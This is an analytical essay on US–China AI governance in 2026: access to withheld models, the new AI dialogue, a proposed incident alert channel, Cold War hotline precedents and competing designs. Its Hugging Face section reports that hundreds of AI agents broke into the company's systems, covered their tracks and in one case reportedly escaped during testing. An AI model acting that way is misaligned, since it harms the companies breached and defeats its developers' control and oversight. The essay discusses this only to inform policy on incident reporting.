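The second test concerns a government that withholds a model because it could help people make biological weapons or break into hospitals. China's texts do not rule this out. The 2023 initiative supports controls that vary with the level of risk, and Xi called in his 2026 speech for measures to prevent malicious use. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University criticises "excessive securitisation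 of technology" but also worries that small groups could gain biological capabilities once restricted to advanced state laboratories. Bessent gave the same reason for wanting a protocol with China, saying that non-state actors must not get hold of the most powerful models.

The governments therefore agree that some users should not have access to some models, but they would disagree about whether a particular refusal was about safety. A government might let its own companies and army use a model that finds software flaws, but bar all foreigners. It would then have to explain why the model is too dangerous for a bank in Nairobi but safe for a bank in New York. It might answer that it can inspect the New York bank and prosecute its staff, but can do neither in Kenya. That difference is real, though it justifies supervision better than a permanent ban. In June 2026, the United States briefly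 banned foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. The ban was based on nationality, so it would have covered even a foreigner working under American supervision.

The safety case for exclusion also depends on the form of access. A government has a strong safety reason to stop the release of model weights, even to friendly countries, because it cannot recall them once people have copied them. It has a weaker reason to block access over the internet, where the provider can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts.

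Withholding a model can be dangerous. If the model finds a flaw in software that hospitals worldwide use, hospitals without access to it remain exposed while others fix their systems. The government withholding the model could share the fix without sharing the model, which would meet much of the foreign hospitals' need at little risk. It could also let foreign experts test the model under supervision, so they don't have to rely on the government's claim that it is dangerous.

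The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offers a precedent for linking access to safeguards. It recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. In return, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Suppliers still refuse to sell most of these members the means to enrich uranium, so even a binding right to a technology has not guaranteed access to its most dangerous parts. In its initiative, China asks for access but offers suppliers no inspections in return. Inspections would also be harder for AI, because a buyer can put a chip or a copied model to a new use without building anything an inspector could see.

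## The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have accepted almost no limits on how they compete over AI, but they have agreed to talk about its dangers. In September 2026 they also agreed to set up a direct line to warn each other of serious AI incidents. By early December neither government had said publicly how the line would work or whether it was open.

### From Geneva to Beijing

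The first official US–China meeting on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and produced no agreement. The Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame this mismatch for the discussion's drift into politics and trade. China also used the meeting to protest against American restrictions on its AI industry.

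The two governments made more progress that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed at a summit in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding and provides no way to check compliance. It also covers only the final decision, so it does not stop either side from using AI to detect an attack or suggest targets. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each already thought the policy sensible, and they negotiated only when and where to announce it.

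Official talks on AI then lapsed until 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic later refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. At their Beijing summit in mid-May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. China confirmed the dialogue but, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), did not give details of its scope or confirm Bessent's timetable.

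It took four months for the US and China to hold the first session that China counts as part of an AI dialogue, on 20 September in New York, during trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. American and Chinese officials had already discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed the alert system in New York and that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion. China's official account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in one sentence at the end.

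### Two texts of one agreement

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published its own list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two passages on AI, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together, are nearly identical:

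| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | They "agreed to establish" it | They "agree to establish" it |
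| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

The difference in names could affect what the agreement covers. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not mention this. The Trump administration uses the term for all AI, but most researchers reserve it for a level of AI that does not yet exist. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could use the narrower meaning to claim that the American text did not cover it.

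The other differences matter less. An October meeting would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the New York talks were the first, and both describe the channel as still to be set up.

Neither text is a treaty, and neither mentions theft, sabotage, distillation or chips. If one government failed to warn the other, the unwarned government could respond only with retorsion (unfriendly but lawful measures), unless the failure also breached an existing legal duty. The Chinese list adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups.

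In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman also said that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, making clear that China did not see a bilateral deal as a substitute for wider rules.

### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences. China's summary of the September agreement had listed none of these subjects. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks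 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had still not announced a date for the dialogue apart from the leaders' own meeting.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. By early December, no separate session of the dialogue had been publicly reported. The governments may count the summit as the promised exchange, or officials may have met privately. Nothing published shows that the two governments compared testing methods or opened the channel.

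The leaders and their officials described the summit's results differently. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed how to define them. The same day, he publicly opposed global regulation of AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presents this as an agreement to establish guardrails, which is more than the quotation supports.

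On 20 November Bessent gave a more specific account, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

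These are different promises. The first would cover software that schedules supply convoys. A state could keep the last one by having a general approve an offensive and then letting AI choose every target. Even the first requires only that a person be involved, which is weaker than the human control that Biden and Xi endorsed for nuclear weapons.

China has not confirmed any of the three versions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as wanting AI to always remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement, the dialogue or the channel. Xi's phrase is consistent with what Bessent described, but Xi has used it before about AI in general. Until China says more, Bessent's account is good evidence that the leaders discussed military AI and sympathised with the same principle, but weak evidence of a shared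 commitment.

### What the channel has to settle

A warning line is useful only if both sides agree in advance on what to report, who answers, how quickly, and what happens next. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for nuclear accidents in a short 1971 treaty. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless.

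The best-developed proposal for AI is Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They published it after the May summit and call their recommendations provisional.

| Question | Public position in early December 2026 | Elmgren and Koh's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What counts? | A "serious" incident, undefined | An event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
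| Who answers? | Unpublished | Foreign ministries, backed by technical agencies |
| How fast? | Promptly, with no deadline | Faster than diplomatic cables or existing hotlines |
| What follows? | Unpublished | An exchange of technical facts, but no argument over blame |

Defining an incident is the hardest part. If the threshold is too low, officials will receive alerts about every chatbot malfunction and stop reading them, but if it is too high, the first message will arrive after the harm is done. Elmgren and Koh exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable, because these do not need an emergency response.

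Bessent described warnings about incidents involving a country's own models. Such warnings work for a closed model on a company's servers, but badly for the many Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. If criminals in a third country used one to attack American hospitals, China would probably learn of it after the United States did.

The person who answers the incident channel needs technical knowledge and the authority to act on it. Companies and universities understand frontier models best, but governments manage crises. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and suggests starting modestly, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies (Xiao, 2026).

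Governments may also hesitate to send a warning for legal reasons. Under the *Corfu Channel* judgment, a state that knows its territory is being used to harm another state may have a duty to warn that other state. A warning would prove what the sender knew and roughly when, and other countries could use it to ask why the sender had not acted sooner. The receiving government would also learn of anything harmful on its own territory, which might trigger its own duty of due diligence. The two governments could reduce this worry by agreeing that a warning is not an admission of responsibility, but neither has published such a clause.

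### Hugging Face as a test

The breach of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, shows the kind of incident the channel might have to handle. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, writes that nearly 700 OpenAI agents coordinated the intrusion and then covered their tracks. Xiao describes a single agent that reportedly escaped during testing, and says an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI helped contain the breach.

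This might not have counted as a reportable incident. The agents did something nobody had ordered, which fits part of Elmgren and Koh's definition, but the definition also requires danger to life or property and an urgent, large-scale response. The known victim was another American company, but China still had a reason to care because Chinese laboratories publish their models on Hugging Face. If the agents had altered the files of a popular model, developers in many countries could have installed the damaged version.

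A better threshold for such cases would depend on how serious an incident could become. Governments could report any AI system that breaks into outside networks without authorisation and that its developer cannot promptly stop, even if it has not yet done much damage. An agent that its developer shut down within minutes would not qualify unless it had already reached networks in the other country.

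The channel would also have failed if the American government had not known about the breach. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Alerts between governments can be no faster than laboratories' reports to their own governments, so each country would need a domestic rule that sets a short deadline for those reports. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that reporting systems in both countries are underdeveloped, but would rather open the channel now than wait for those systems to improve.

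Suppose the agents had broken into Alibaba instead. Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American computers and hiding the evidence, which looks a lot like a state operation. Washington could have sent an early message explaining that the agents came from a company's test, describing their methods and listing the addresses they were using so that Alibaba could block them.

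China could have checked some of the technical details instead of taking the explanation on trust. But a government running a covert operation could send the same message and call it an accident. The channel therefore has to carry enough evidence to make a false excuse risky, although neither government will want to reveal much about how its best models work or how it detects intruders.

How Hugging Face contained the breach is encouraging, but it is little evidence about the channel. A downloadable model can help a victim without the model's developer or the Chinese government doing anything at the time.

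### Hotlines, ships and unanswered calls

The usual comparison for an AI channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, urgent messages had taken hours to arrive. The hotline carried text, not speech, which gave each side time to translate and think, and its operators sent test messages around the clock. The leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israel attacked the American spy ship *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the ship were only going to investigate. An AI channel would serve much the same purpose, letting one side explain an alarming action before the other misreads it.

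The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 went further. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other, which sometimes led to collisions. The agreement required ships to keep clear of one another and banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing vessel. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not end. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, where the governments disagreed about the right of passage. The agreement's rules on conduct probably mattered more than its meetings, and the AI channel has no such rules.

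China and the United States signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998. It created regular talks about safety at sea but did not at first set rules for encounters. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The talks have nonetheless continued, with interruptions. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed in April 2024.

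China has also left urgent calls unanswered. According to Elmgren and Koh, nobody picked up when the Americans called the Beijing–Washington hotline after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after the Hainan collision. A separate defence line went unused during Pelosi's visit and when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Calls on that line also require 48 hours' notice, so it would be useless for responding to an AI agent that can enter a network in minutes.

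An unanswered call may be a deliberate protest, or it may mean that officials dare not speak before their leaders have agreed on a position. Elmgren and Koh therefore want civilian agencies to run the AI line and use it routinely for small matters, so that a call is not itself a political event. Routine use is a good idea and served the 1963 hotline well. Civilian control would less clearly help, since the line that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 connected political leaders.

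An incident channel can correct a mistake, but it cannot do much when one government is acting on purpose. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk centres to exchange messages about cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to tell Russia to stop interfering in the American election. Russia received the message but denied interfering.

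### Competing designs

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also from IAPS, Godek and Elmgren propose a permanent body modelled on the maritime talks. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. The body would agree on definitions, share information about risks and domestic rules, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. The two countries would build it in phases and adapt their existing defence channels for military AI.

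The proposal's most useful feature is the review of past incidents. After a false alarm, the two sides could compare what each had seen and correct the procedure before a more serious incident. But the proposal gives the body many tasks, and the maritime precedent shows that a standing forum is easy to suspend.

Elmgren and Koh describe a narrower channel. It would be voluntary, impose no enforceable commitments, and deal with malfunctions, loss of control, theft by outsiders and misuse by non-state actors. On the American side, the State Department could run it with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests leading companies' models. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator.

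They would send "clearly adversarial" incidents attributed to states through other mechanisms. That would keep accusations out of the channel, but the most dangerous cases are unlikely to be clear at the start. If a Chinese training run failed after an unexplained intrusion, Beijing might suspect American sabotage, and the channel would be most useful if officials could use it to ask about the intrusion. Officials should be able to raise any incident whose cause is uncertain, and end the discussion only once the evidence points to a state.

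MacCarthy and Schonander want something closer to a working group of engineers than a crisis mechanism. Specialists from the two countries would compare how they test models for dangerous cyber or weapons abilities and how they reduce the risks. They might also promise to call each other about urgent developments. Neither side would have to make concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this more realistic than the analyst Paul Triolo's proposal to define red lines for areas such as cyber operations and model theft, or former Biden official Chris McGuire's hope for limits on both countries' AI.

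They also advise against aiming for shared norms, which goes too far if the exchange is to support an incident channel. Officials can share test results without a treaty, but they need a common expectation about when to warn each other, and that expectation is itself a norm.

It is also an open question which part of government should run the dialogue. Bessent, a finance official, has led it for the United States. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry describes the New York session as part of the trade consultations. Yet China's September list has separate entries for the AI dialogue and trade, and its foreign ministry also speaks for the dialogue. Trade negotiators have access to their leaders, but they are used to exchanging concessions, and a warning about a runaway AI agent should not have to wait for a trade deal.

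### China's conditions

Chinese scholars who favour the dialogue insist above all on reciprocity. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, supports exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance systems that the United States alone defines. She also wants the agenda limited to high-risk subjects, and warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Her third condition is that the two powers should not exclude other countries from AI governance.

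Reciprocity in the channel would mean at least joint definitions and equal duties to report. China also seems to want this officially. Khalid reports that before the September talks, a Chinese state broadcaster's commentary account aired procedural conditions, starting with joint definitions.

The United States and China may share different amounts of information even if they have the same duty to report incidents. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved American AI agents, partly because American companies disclosed them. If Chinese laboratories had similar accidents and kept quiet, the United States would reveal its systems' weaknesses and learn little in return. China might worry that its reports would give Washington reasons to restrict Chinese models. Both risks would be smaller if the two countries began with a short list of incidents that each must report, such as an uncontrolled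 agent in the other's networks.

Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. In November, however, the United States announced its rule on remote access to chips on the 16th and brought it into force on the 19th, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Xiao criticises Beijing as well, for failing to publish a clear agenda and so leaving the Americans to shape the discussion.

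Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggests building on the 2024 nuclear statement by inviting Britain, France and Russia to join it. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, so he also suggests working out in more detail which uses are acceptable.

### Should chips and distillation stay off the table?

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the talks should exclude export controls, because the two governments share an interest in preventing accidents however they settle their dispute over chips. McGuire, who wants much tighter controls, also supports narrow safety talks that leave them out. Khalid makes a similar argument about distillation, which was reportedly on the agenda for September. He sees the accusation as a grievance rather than a shared problem, and argues that by pressing it the United States would lose cooperation on threats to its own networks.

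The record partly supports this side. The Geneva meeting failed after it turned to wider disputes, while the September talks set chip controls aside and led to an agreement within a week. The Shenzhen summit went ahead despite the remote-access rule, though Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the disputes over AI chips as unresolved. Washington and Moscow did not have to limit their missiles before setting up the Cold War hotline.

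The objection to such talks is that they do not address the dangerous part of the relationship. A line for reporting accidents will not stop a government from stealing model weights or sabotaging a data centre, or slow a race that leaves laboratories less time to test their systems. China can also complain that the supposedly neutral agenda favours the United States, which gets help with accidents while keeping its advantage in chips. Xiao accepts that competition will continue, but warns that the dialogue could be "overshadowed" by it if the two governments' policies contradict their stated aims.

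Bringing disputes into negotiations has worked before. In 2015, China made a pledge on commercial hacking under threat of sanctions. A dialogue confined to shared technical risks would probably not have produced it. But the pledge weakened once the wider relationship deteriorated, and an emergency line should keep working when that happens.

It is also unclear how much China would concede in exchange for chips. Khalid notes that Beijing discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 after Washington allowed them, and concludes that China will not trade away technological self-sufficiency. Bessent has also described a "paucity" of Chinese orders. But Chinese laboratories still rent advanced chips abroad, so they might value an offer to relax the November rule more than permission to buy the H200 on American terms.

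The case for separation is convincing for the channel but weak for everything else. Both countries benefit from knowing when a strange intrusion is an accident, even during a trade war, so neither should offer to open the line as a concession or threaten to close it as a punishment. Limits on theft, sabotage or export restrictions are different, because one side usually loses more than the other by accepting them. The two governments will need to bargain over those limits, and chips, minerals and distillation are among the few things they can bargain with.

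The two kinds of talks will be hard to keep separate while the same officials run both. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that they may also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there.
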